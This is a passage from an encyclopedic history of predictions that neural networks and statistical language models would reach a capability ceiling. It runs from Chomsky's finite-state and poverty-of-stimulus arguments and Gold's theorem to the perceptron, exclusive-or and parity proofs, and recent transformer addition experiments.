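# Predictions that neural networks and deep learning would reach a capability ceiling, from 1956 to 2026

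## What it means to predict a ceiling

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since the 1950s, linguists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and many AI researchers have argued that such programs, and related statistical methods, will reach a ceiling, meaning that they will lack some ability however much more they learn. People have used the heading "the limits of deep learning" for very different kinds of argument, from mathematical proofs about what a network can compute to warnings that investors will lose patience. These arguments have to be separated before anyone can judge which predictions came true.

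### Networks, training and rules

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. What the network learns is stored in its weights. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2016) compared the weights to knobs on a machine. Training means running an example through the machine, measuring the error of the output, turning every knob slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating this with further examples until the knobs settle. In symbols, each weight W changes to W − η·∂E/∂W, where E is the error and η is a small step size. Deep learning usually means applying this procedure to networks with many layers.

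A statistical language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Nobody needs to label the examples, because the text itself contains the right answer, such as "160" after "82+78=". Most LLMs are transformers, a type of network in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text use information from other positions. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and people or a checking program score them. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, even if they don't resemble existing text.

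The programmer of a symbolic system writes explicit rules for manipulating explicit symbols. A rule for addition might be to add the digits in the rightmost column, write the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and move one column left. The rule isn't specific to particular digits, so it works for numbers of any length. A neural network has to learn weights that have the same effect from example sums alone. According to Millière's *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024), early cognitive science mostly explained human thought as computation over structured symbols. Many predictions of a ceiling came from that view.

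### Five different claims

An expressive limit is a claim that no setting of a system's weights can compute a given function. Establishing one requires a proof, but a single set of weights that computes the function is enough to refute it, even if somebody worked those weights out by hand. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists a proof that for any function from sequences to sequences, some transformer approximates it, though the number of layers may grow exponentially with the length of the input. But it also lists a proof that standard transformers with finite numerical precision cannot carry out every computation that a general-purpose computer can.

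Such proofs hold for an idealised network and may no longer apply if the idealisation changes slightly. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives the example of PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. In 2020 Hahn had proved, for two formal models of attention, that no transformer computes PARITY at every length. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak found that layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers, breaks an assumption of the proof and lets a transformer compute PARITY, but they could not get one to learn it.

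A system has a learnability limit when it could represent a solution but cannot learn it from the data it gets. Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers have this limit on PARITY, which reports whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. For a random string of n bits, they count how many single-bit flips would change the correct answer. The count is always n for PARITY, averages about √n for MAJORITY, which reports whether more than half the bits are ones, and is 1 for FIRST, which returns the first bit. They prove that if a transformer's weights are changed at random by a tiny amount, the expected squared change in its output on long enough inputs is at least the average count divided by 2n, minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. This lower bound is about one half for PARITY, however small the change in the weights, but falls towards zero for MAJORITY and FIRST as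 the inputs get longer. Weights that compute PARITY on long strings are therefore surrounded by weights that compute something else, and gradient descent will almost certainly miss them.

Refuting a learnability claim requires training such a system successfully on the kind of data the claim allowed. The claim must also name the architecture, because recurrent networks, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running state, learn PARITY easily. Even a proof may not matter in practice, because it can apply only to inputs far longer than any that people use. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) presents a proof that transformers cannot learn PARITY or FIRST once the inputs are long enough, yet in the experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, transformers learn FIRST well.

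Under a resource limit, weights that would achieve the goal exist and training would find them, but the data, computing power or money runs out first. Anyone who reaches the goal with the available resources refutes a prediction of such a limit. Since computing gets cheaper, the prediction means little without a date or an amount.

Saying that a system performs without understanding is different from predicting a ceiling on its performance. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese produces flawless Chinese replies by following instructions. Because the thought experiment assumes the replies are flawless, no observed reply could count against its conclusion. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh say in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that readers often take the argument to predict nothing testable. A similar claim could be made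 about addition. In the experiments of *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learned to get the leading digits of a sum right first and the units last, whereas a person works from the units leftward because carries move in that direction. Someone who thinks that understanding addition means following the carries could deny that such a network understands it, even if it scored 100%.

Refuting a claim of this kind requires a criterion of understanding. If the criterion is an internal mechanism, researchers can look for it inside the network. If the criterion is success on altered versions of a task, the claim is a prediction about performance, which an ordinary test can settle. Millière describes such a test. One researcher reported that GPT-3, an LLM, handled a story about a character's mistaken belief about as well as a nine-year-old child. Another changed small details of the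 story, and GPT-3 no longer succeeded.

The last kind of prediction is that funding will fall. An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced money for, and interest in, AI research. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article on the quarrel between supporters of symbolic AI and of neural networks, recounts a warning by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the limitations of neural networks could cause one. The warning combines a technical claim with a financial one, and either can be true without the other. Investors may withdraw when interest rates rise even though the technology is still improving, or they may keep funding a technology for years after it has stalled. Only spending figures can refute a prediction of a winter, and only if the forecaster has said how far funding would fall and by when.

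### Ten-digit addition

Suppose a critic predicts that no neural network will reliably add ten-digit numbers. Researchers have studied addition closely enough to test this prediction.

If the claim is about what a network can express, it is false. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. To pass, an entry must correctly add at least 99% of 10,000 new random pairs. In one category, contestants may set the weights by hand. By April 2026, the smallest entry had ten adjustable numbers and got every test sum right.

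In the contest's second category, which requires training by a general-purpose method, the smallest model with a perfect score had 62 adjustable numbers. So the critic is also wrong about learnability, at least for networks whose builders shaped the design and training with addition in mind. But the critic might mean only a standard transformer trained on sums of up to three digits. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews experiments in which transformers, given specially formatted numbers, handled sums two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. If that ratio holds, a transformer trained on three digits would reach nine digits at most. The critic would then be right about learnability but still wrong about expression, since the hand-set weights show that a transformer can do the task.

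The narrower claim also needs explicit conditions. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), a transformer trained only on addition failed on problems longer than those in its training data. Training on longer related tasks as well helped it add longer numbers, though not from every random starting point. *Rational Transductors* (2026) presents a different architecture that trained on sums of 10 to 40 digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake.

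For a network that can only memorise, the claim is true as a resource limit. There are 10^20 ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and one pass through them at a billion pairs a second would take more than 3,000 years. The claim is false of this network as an expressive or a learnability limit, because suitable weights exist if the network is large enough, and training on all the pairs would find them. The contest entries avoid the resource problem because training found something much shorter than a table of 10^20 answers, which 62 numbers could not hold.

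Whether a model can do something "reliably" depends on the accuracy required. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave addition problems to four commercial LLMs with calculators and other tools switched off. They estimated the length at which each model got half its sums entirely right, which was 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. If errors struck each digit independently, Grok 4 would get about 91% of ten-digit sums right. The true figure was probably higher, because Hou and colleagues found that accuracy stays close to perfect on short problems and then drops more steeply than independent errors would predict. A prediction that LLMs could not reliably add ten-digit numbers is therefore wrong for all four models if "reliably" means 90% accuracy, but may still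 hold if it means 99.99%.

### Scoring a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including statements that something is impossible. Four questions clarify what such a statement commits its author to.

1. Did the author give a date? Alan Turing's estimate that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000 came due in 2000. An undated "never" does not come due: one success refutes it, and no run of failures proves it.
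2. Which systems did the claim cover? A theorem about networks with one layer does not extend to networks with fifty.
3. What would count as failure? This takes a task, a pass mark and conditions, among them that the test questions did not leak into the training data, a fault known as contamination.
4. Did the author mean the systems of the day or all future ones? "Current networks cannot do this" stays true of those networks after their successors have done it. The Boeing engineer whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, who said of a ten-seat airliner that nobody would ever build a bigger plane, has no such defence.

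Optimistic predictions such as "human-level AI is near" are as hard to score as "deep learning will hit a wall", and for the same reasons.

Authors often leave open exactly what they are predicting, so readers have to choose an interpretation. Armstrong and colleagues warn against stretching an opponent's claim and trimming one's own, and recommend the most reasonable version that a test could refute. They try this on the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence of logic. His argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, so they extract a weaker prediction, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. Lucas might well have rejected this version. A prediction extracted this way is better evidence about the argument than about its author's foresight, so its success or failure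 should count for less in judging the author.

### A term that moved

It is hardest to settle which systems a claim covered when the claim is about "deep learning", because the field's founders have used the term in different senses. One of LeCun's slides reads "Deep Learning = The Entire Machine is Trainable", and the textbook chapter Packt's *Components of a deep learning system* paraphrases his definition as a language for building models out of adjustable modules, provided each module can pass back information on how its inputs should change. Under that definition, a ceiling on deep learning would be a ceiling on nearly every machine that learns by small corrections, which is far more than most critics meant. In December 2019 Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, another founder, in Montreal. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) found that the two agreed on building hybrid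 systems but disagreed over terminology. Marcus later complained, in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, that Bengio had named a basis in neurology as deep learning's only commitment, and that he had heard the opposite extreme from others. He had some grounds for complaint, since LeCun's least favourite description of deep learning, according to Gomes's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, is that it works just like the brain.

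One change since then is that developers use reinforcement learning to make LLMs better at writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a University of Illinois course exercise, for example, students train a small language model to answer 82+78 outright, and then train it to write out the column sums and carries first. This matters for predictions of a ceiling because a limit on networks that answer at once need not hold for networks that write out intermediate steps. The obstacle that Hahn and Rofin found for PARITY disappears once the transformer may write down such steps.

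Tools change the system further. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained two kinds of non-transformer network on demonstrations of addition with five-digit numbers. The networks could then add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly if they were allowed to write out steps and use a tool over several turns, but without those aids they managed little or nothing beyond the training length. This raises the question of whether the addition was done by the networks or by the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. Papailiopoulos requires the surrounding code in his contest to be general enough to serve a different task with different weights. Code that lines up the digits or keeps track of the carry is doing the sum itself.

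Few predictions came with a rule like that. Suppose a critic said in 2018 that deep learning would never manage some task, and an LLM now manages it by writing and running a program. Supporters of deep learning will say the prediction was refuted. The critic can reply that the program is symbolic, and some critics do argue that today's systems are already neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit rules. We have to judge the dispute by the wording of the claim, read with the systems of its own year in mind. If the wording leaves the question open, neither side has shown that it was right.

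## Chomsky's case against statistical models of language, 1956 to 2011

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, modelled English text as a chain in which the probability of each word depends only on the few words before it. From 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that such a chain cannot serve as a grammar, and he and others later argued that no child could learn a language from statistics alone. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Chomsky's work helped make hand-written rules the main method of language processing in the 1960s and 1970s. Whether his arguments also imply a capability ceiling for machines depends on which models they cover and what he meant them to prove.

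### Nested sentences and finite-state machines

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky required a grammar of English to be a finite device that produces every grammatical sentence and no ungrammatical ones. The simplest candidate is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and emits a word each time it moves from one to another. The words it can emit next depend only on its current state, so that state has to record everything about the earlier words that still matters.

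Some English words constrain others much later in the sentence. "If" pairs with "then" and "either" pairs with "or", and a whole sentence can stand between the two words. That sentence can contain its own pair, as in "If either the ferry stops or the bridge closes, then the island runs short of food." The grammar allows another layer, though the result is clumsy: "If either if it snows, then the ferry stops, or the bridge closes, then the island runs short of food."

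Suppose a sentence begins with m opening words, each either "if" or "either". There are 2^m possible openings, and each needs its own series of closing words, in reverse order. If the machine has fewer than 2^m states, two different openings must lead to the same state, and from there the machine can finish both in the same ways. If it can finish one opening correctly, it can also finish the other wrongly, with a mismatched pair such as "either ... then". Ten opening words require at least 1,024 states, and twenty require more than a million. English has no rule limiting the depth of nesting, so no fixed number of states is enough.

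Nobody talks like this, and Chomsky considered that objection. He replied that if there were a maximum depth, a finite-state grammar would exist, because a plain list of sentences is one, but it would be too complex to be useful. That reply concerns the size of the description, so it applies only if someone has to write out the states. A row of twenty on-off switches has more than a million states, and nobody needs to list them. Every computer with a fixed memory is strictly a finite-state machine. The theorem is correct, but it does not establish how well such a machine can handle sentences of the length people produce.

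Chomsky's argument covers two kinds of statistical model. One is Shannon's chain, which conditions each word on the previous n words. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), shows that the chain fails even on a case simpler than unlimited nesting. "I never, ever, ever fiddle with electrical equipment" needs "fiddle", while "She never, ever, ever" needs "fiddles", and once "ever" is repeated more than n times, the previous n words no longer include the subject. The other kind is a finite-state machine with probabilities on its moves. It can handle Norvig's case, since its state can record the subject for as long as necessary. Chomsky gave the example of a three-state machine that produces an a, any number of b's and another a, or else a c, any number of b's and another c. However, a finite-state machine still can't handle unlimited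 nesting.

The proof does not apply to a probabilistic phrase-structure grammar. Phrase-structure rules replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, as in "Sentence → if Sentence, then Sentence" and "Sentence → either Sentence or Sentence". Together with rules for simple sentences, these two produce the nested examples to any depth. Assigning each rule a probability gives a statistical model without the finite-state machine's limit. Norvig argues more generally that a model without probabilities is the same as a probabilistic model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so adding probabilities can never reduce what a model can express. The finite-state machine fails because it lacks memory, whether or not it uses probabilities.

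Chomsky also rejected phrase-structure grammar, but for different reasons. He did not know whether such a grammar could generate all of English. He objected that it made simple regularities complicated, such as the relation between "the man ate the food" and "the food was eaten by the man", and he proposed additional rules, called transformations, that turn one structure into another. David Lightfoot (2002), in his *Introduction* to the second edition of Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), recalls that the book began as notes for undergraduate classes. It included finite-state machines to prepare students for the failure of much richer systems.

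### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Another of Chomsky's arguments was aimed at statistics itself. He compared two strings of the same five words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise the first as a grammatical sentence. They read the first with ordinary intonation and the second like a list, and they find the first easier to remember. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no part of either string had ever occurred in English. In *Syntactic Structures* he inferred that any statistical model of grammaticality would have to reject both "on identical grounds". A single calculation can refute this prediction, unlike most of what he wrote about statistics.

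It does hold for the simplest word-pair model. That model estimates the probability of word w2 after word w1 as the number of times the pair occurs in the training text divided by the number of times w1 occurs. It multiplies the probabilities of successive pairs to get the probability of a sentence. A pair that never occurred gets zero, which makes the sentence's probability zero. If both strings contain an unseen pair, both get zero and the model cannot distinguish them.

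But the zeros come from estimating probabilities from raw counts. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good had published a better method, which he owed to Alan Turing. It sets aside some probability for events that have not yet been observed, which statisticians now call smoothing. The crudest version adds one to every count, so that an unseen pair gets a small probability instead of none. Smoothing removes the zeros but does not by itself recover the grammar. Two words that have never followed "colorless" still get the same probability after it, even if one is an adjective and the other a verb. To tell them apart, a model has to apply what it learns from the pairs it has seen to the pairs it hasn't.

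Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, did this with hidden word classes. His model computes

p(w2|w1) = Σ_c p(w2|c) · p(c|w1),

where the sum runs over all classes c. The first word gives a probability for each class, and each class gives a probability for the second word. To take invented numbers, suppose that "colorless" leads to class 7 half the time, because the words that did follow it in the training text mostly belong there, and that class 7 produces "green" once in a thousand. The pair "colorless green" then gets a probability of about 0.0005 even if it never occurred. If "ideas" leads to class 7 only 2% of the time, "ideas green" gets 0.00002, which is 25 times less.

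The model learns the classes from word pairs without labels. The training procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts from arbitrary probabilities, calculates how likely each class is given each observed pair, uses the results to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model with only 16 classes needs about 320,000 probabilities, while a full table of word pairs needs 100 million.

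Pereira used 16 classes and trained the model on newspaper text, though he names neither the newspaper nor the amount. The model gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. If we ignore the frequencies of the two opening words, that is a factor of about 21 for each of the four word pairs, so a moderate difference in probability at each step was enough to produce the large ratio.

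Chomsky's sentence is famous enough for newspapers to have printed it, which would have contaminated the training data, so Norvig repeated the test on books published between 1800 and 1954. He used a cruder model, with smoothing but no word classes, and still found the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times as probable as its reversal. He also found that pairs of neighbouring words from the sentence had occurred in print, contrary to Chomsky's assumption. The linguist Jon Sprouse and colleagues concede that the argument fails for this example, but their count of three-word sequences makes the reversal only about 38 times less probable. All three calculations contradict the claim about "any statistical model", though the size of the ratio evidently depends a great deal on the model.

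Pereira's results do not show that being grammatical is the same as being probable. The two strings he compared contain the same words, which makes the comparison easy. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short mistake made of common ones, so no probability cut-off would separate English from non-English. Chomsky had also anticipated models that use word classes. In a footnote to *Syntactic Structures*, he pointed to strings like "the man who ... are here", where a phrase of any length can fill the gap. Each half could belong to a grammatical sentence, but the whole string is ungrammatical. Pereira's model predicts each word from only the one before it, so it would miss this error, though a probabilistic phrase-structure grammar could catch it. In the same footnote, Chomsky wrote that statistical models of how people use language could be "quite rewarding"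 once the grammar was known.

### What a child could learn

The poverty of the stimulus, an argument about learning, is strongest when the evidence fits two rules and children still choose the right one. Chomsky's standard example is the English yes-or-no question. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a child could explain this by moving either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?", while moving the main clause's "is" produces the correct "Is the man who is tall happy?"

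Suppose children seldom or never hear a question that distinguishes the two rules, and nobody tells them which sentences are wrong, yet they adopt the second rule without trying the first, which looks simpler. What they heard cannot explain this choice, so something in the learner must have excluded the first rule in advance. The argument's conclusion is that this innate constraint is specific to language, because the correct rule refers to clauses, which seem to have no counterpart outside language.

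As a prediction about machines, this would be a learnability limit, meaning that a general-purpose learner given only what a child hears will not acquire the grammar. A machine that learned the grammar from far more text than any child hears would not refute this prediction.

Pereira accepts that every learner needs some restriction on the hypotheses it will consider. Without one, it can fit the sentences it has heard and go wrong on all others. But he rejects the inference that the restriction must be specific to language. Learning theory measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn by how many distinctions its members can draw between samples, whatever the hypotheses are about. He also disputes the facts, citing the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who found in 1996 that the sentences supposedly missing from children's experience occur fairly often, and adding that children hear speech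 in a setting that offers clues to its meaning. The first objection leaves room for a weaker argument, because children might still have an innate bias that happens to suit language without being specific to it.

Chomsky was further from this compromise than many summaries suggest. In a comment on *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, a 2026 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman describes Chomsky's position as the view that no fundamental aspect of language comes from experience. The post quotes LeCun, who read Chomsky's debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget as a student in the 1980s and decided that Chomsky had to be wrong, because "we learn everything".

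Chomsky also objected that a child cannot learn the values of 10^9 parameters in a childhood of 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Norvig answered that nobody proposes learning them one at a time. A smoothing rule sets huge numbers of rarely used parameters at once, and each new sentence adjusts many others.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold seemed to prove that learning from examples is not enough. In his setup, a presenter picks a language, defined as a set of strings, from a fixed class of languages and gives the learner its sentences one at a time. The sentences may come in any order and may be repeated, but every sentence of the language must eventually appear, and no others may. After each sentence the learner names a grammar. The learner "identifies the language in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the same grammar and that grammar generates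 exactly the right language. The learner need not be able to detect when it has reached this point.

Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every language in the class in every order the presenter might choose.

In the proof, the presenter orders the sentences so that the learner never settles on an answer. Take the infinite language whose sentences are a, aa, aaa and so on. The presenter repeats "a" until the learner names the language that contains only "a". The learner must do this eventually, because that finite language is in the class and may be the right one. The presenter then repeats "aa" until the learner names the language that contains only "a" and "aa", moves on to "aaa", and continues like this for ever. Every sentence of the infinite language appears, so this is a legitimate presentation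 of it, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often.

The theorem applies to both the finite-state languages and the phrase-structure languages, because each forms a class of this kind. Norvig reports that Chomsky and others took it to mean that children need an innate language organ. That inference relies on each of Gold's assumptions, and the result changes if one of them is dropped. Gold proved that a learner who is also told which strings are not sentences can identify every phrase-structure language. The theorem also does not apply to any class with a finite number of languages. Chomsky later proposed such a class, in which an innate grammar has a fixed set of switches and the child only learns their settings. Pereira replies that learning does not require this much restriction, and that the restriction may not help, because searching a finite but enormous set can still take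 too long.

In his 1969 Stanford thesis, J. J. Horning replaced Gold's presenter with a probabilistic grammar that generates sentences at random, and gave the learner an initial preference for simpler grammars. Gold's presenter could withhold "aaaa" for as long as it took to mislead the learner, but a random source cannot be relied on to do so. Suppose that the infinite language produces a string of n a's with probability 1/2^n. Each string then has a 7 in 8 chance of being at most three letters long. The infinite language would produce 100 such strings in a row less than twice in a million attempts, so a learner who sees such a run can practically rule that language out. The learner can therefore treat the absence of a sentence as evidence that it is not in the language, even though nobody labels any sentence as wrong.

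Horning showed that such a learner can identify probabilistic phrase-structure grammars to within an arbitrarily small error. Gold's theorem therefore does not prove that statistical learning of such grammars is impossible. But a guarantee about what happens in the long run is of little comfort to a child. Pereira points out that these early results did not say how much data a learner needs, and that finding the best probabilities from raw sentences is in most cases computationally intractable. By 2011 nobody had trained a system on a child's share of language and shown that it had learned the grammar. *The experiments on this question mostly came later, with neural language models.*

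### Speech recognition without a grammar

Meanwhile engineers had found a use for the word chains. At IBM, from the 1970s, a group under Frederick Jelinek treated speech recognition as a problem of guessing what a speaker had said from a noisy signal. For a sound recording A, their system looked for the word sequence W with the largest value of

p(A|W) · p(W).

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sounds, and the second how likely anyone is to say them. "The mail is late" and "the male is late" fit the sounds equally well, so only the second factor can distinguish them. To estimate it, the group counted sequences of three words in large amounts of text and smoothed the counts with a method that Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer published in 1980. Chomsky had dismissed almost exactly this kind of model as a theory of grammar.

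The statistical approach came to dominate speech recognition. In 2000, Pereira described speech recognition as one of the statistical school's practical successes, which he attributed mainly to faster computers with more storage. A version of *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* online in 2019 states that all major speech recognisers were probabilistic and learned from data, and that most relied on hidden Markov models. These are finite-state machines whose states must be inferred from their output, so the most successful speech technology had the limitation that Chomsky had proved for finite-state machines.

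Statistical speech recognition could succeed despite Chomsky's proof because its task is very different. A recogniser only has to rank possible transcriptions, not separate English from non-English, and people rarely dictate sentences with deeply nested clauses. The 1956 paper did not predict that statistical machines could never transcribe speech, and such a prediction would have been wrong.

Researchers also spent a long time trying the alternative, which was to write the rules of language by hand. Millière notes that the hand-written systems of the 1960s and 1970s took a great deal of labour, broke down when people varied their wording, and struggled with ambiguity. Norvig spent about 14 years trying to make language systems work with logical rules before he switched to statistical models. He writes that he saw colleagues make the same switch, and none switch back the other way.

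### The exchange of 2011

In May 2011 MIT marked its 150th anniversary with a symposium on brains, minds and machines. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* lists Chomsky on a panel with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the linguist Barbara Partee and others. When the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the success of statistical models, Chomsky said there had been some successes but a lot of failures, and he complained of a new notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reported that he compared researchers who used such models to someone who produces a statistical simulation of a bee's dance without asking why the bee dances.

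Norvig, then at Google, addressed this in his essay. He had the better case on whether statistical models had failed, at least in engineering. He could cite search engines and machine translation as well as speech recognition. Statistical translation systems were the best for every language pair except Japanese and English, where a hybrid system roughly tied with them.

Chomsky and Norvig disagreed about explanation and the purpose of science. Norvig illustrates the issue by counting the handshakes when every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the number for n justices, and so does a table with ten entries, from 0 handshakes for no justices to 36 for nine. The formula also shows why the number is what it is, and what would happen if Congress added a justice. Chomsky thought a statistical model of language resembled the table.

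Norvig answered that short explanations of messy subjects are often false. He tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of text. "I before E" alone was right 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowered that to 75%, because words like "science" and "species" outnumber those that obey the exception. He also reviewed recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and judged every article to be more concerned with accurate description than with insight, though he admitted he might be biased. He claimed only that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model is scientifically on the right track.

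Statistical systems became useful in speech recognition and related fields, so anyone who expected them to stay useless was wrong. That success does not test Chomsky's claim about explanation, because a transcript can be perfect whether or not we learn anything about human language from the system that made it. Chomsky also accepted some uses of statistics. In his answer to Pinker, which Language Log published as a transcript, he approves of work that finds the boundaries between words by combining the probability that one sound follows another with the rhythm of speech. He thought this work made sense because it used the structure of language.

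In 1956, Chomsky had proposed testing how well a grammar explains language by checking whether it gives two structures to sentences that people can understand in two ways. "They are flying planes" can mean that pilots are flying planes or that specks on the horizon are planes in flight, and a phrase-structure grammar yields one analysis for each meaning. A word chain gives the sentence a single probability and does not distinguish the meanings. A probabilistic phrase-structure grammar gives both analyses and a probability for each, so by this test a statistical model can explain as much as the grammar inside it.

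## The perceptron theorems and what was concluded from them, 1958 to 1989

Chomsky's proof about finite-state machines was correct, but it covered fewer statistical models than many readers assumed. Many people made a similar mistake about *Perceptrons* (1969), a book on neural networks by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. Minsky and Papert proved that a simple network called the perceptron cannot make certain judgements about pictures if each of its parts takes in only a few points of the picture. They also guessed that training more layers would not help, and many people came to believe they had proved this too.

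### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published the design of the perceptron in 1958. The first hardware version, the Mark I, had a "retina" of 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid. Random wiring connected each of its 512 association units to a small share of the photocells. The association units fed eight response units, which produced the output. Only the weights between the association and response units could change, so the machine had one trainable layer.

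A response unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The learning rule changes the weights and threshold only when the unit makes a mistake. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by one. If the unit fired wrongly, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by one.

Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, the perceptron's learning rule finds such a set after a finite number of mistakes. A short proof from 1962 treats the threshold as one more weight and collects all the weights in a vector w, which starts at zero. Let u be a vector of length 1 that classifies every example correctly by a margin of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest example. Each correction raises w·u by at least γ, so after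 M mistakes w·u is at least Mγ. Each correction also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because w was pointing the wrong way for that example. The length of w is therefore at most R√M. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ R√M, so M ≤ R²/γ².

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer, and in 97 of 100 trials the perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of a field (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported Rosenblatt's forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after a further, difficult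 step, translate speech as they heard it.

The demonstration was much more modest than the forecasts. A perceptron grouped pictures by how far they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles if the shapes had appeared on either side at random. Rosenblatt admitted this in print. In 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems, and he was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. He put no date on his forecasts. Neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech, but they have many trained layers and took decades and far more than one step to develop.

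### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit computes it with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

- (0,0) must not fire the unit, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1,0) must fire it, so w₁ > θ.
- (0,1) must fire it, so w₂ > θ.
- (1,1) must not fire it, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so the learning rule will never stop making mistakes.

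Adding one hidden unit, a unit between the input and the output, solves the problem. In the network Olazaran gives, the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
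|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that extra layers remove them. Rosenblatt's full machine can even compute exclusive-or itself, if its random wiring happens to supply an association unit that does the hidden unit's job. Minsky and Papert therefore had to ask the harder question of how much of the picture the association units must take in.

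### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points that any one of its association units depends on. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. Exclusive-or has order 2. They limited the order because there would otherwise be nothing to prove. An association unit that could take in the whole picture and compute anything from it could compute the answer itself.

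On a retina, parity, which later caused trouble for transformers too, concerns the number of black points. Minsky and Papert proved that on a retina of n points its order is n, so at least one association unit must depend on every point. The proof has four steps:

1. Any association unit equals a weighted sum of simpler units, each of which fires when all the points in some set are black. "p is black and q is white", for example, is "p is black" minus "p and q are both black". A perceptron of order k needs only sets of up to k points.
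2. Moving the black points around does not change parity. Averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the retina therefore gives another perceptron that computes parity, in which all sets of the same size have the same weight.
3. If m points are black, the number of all-black sets of size j is a polynomial in m of degree j. For pairs it is m(m − 1)/2. The total sum is thus a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
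4. As m goes from 0 to n, the sum has to change sides of the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k is at least n.

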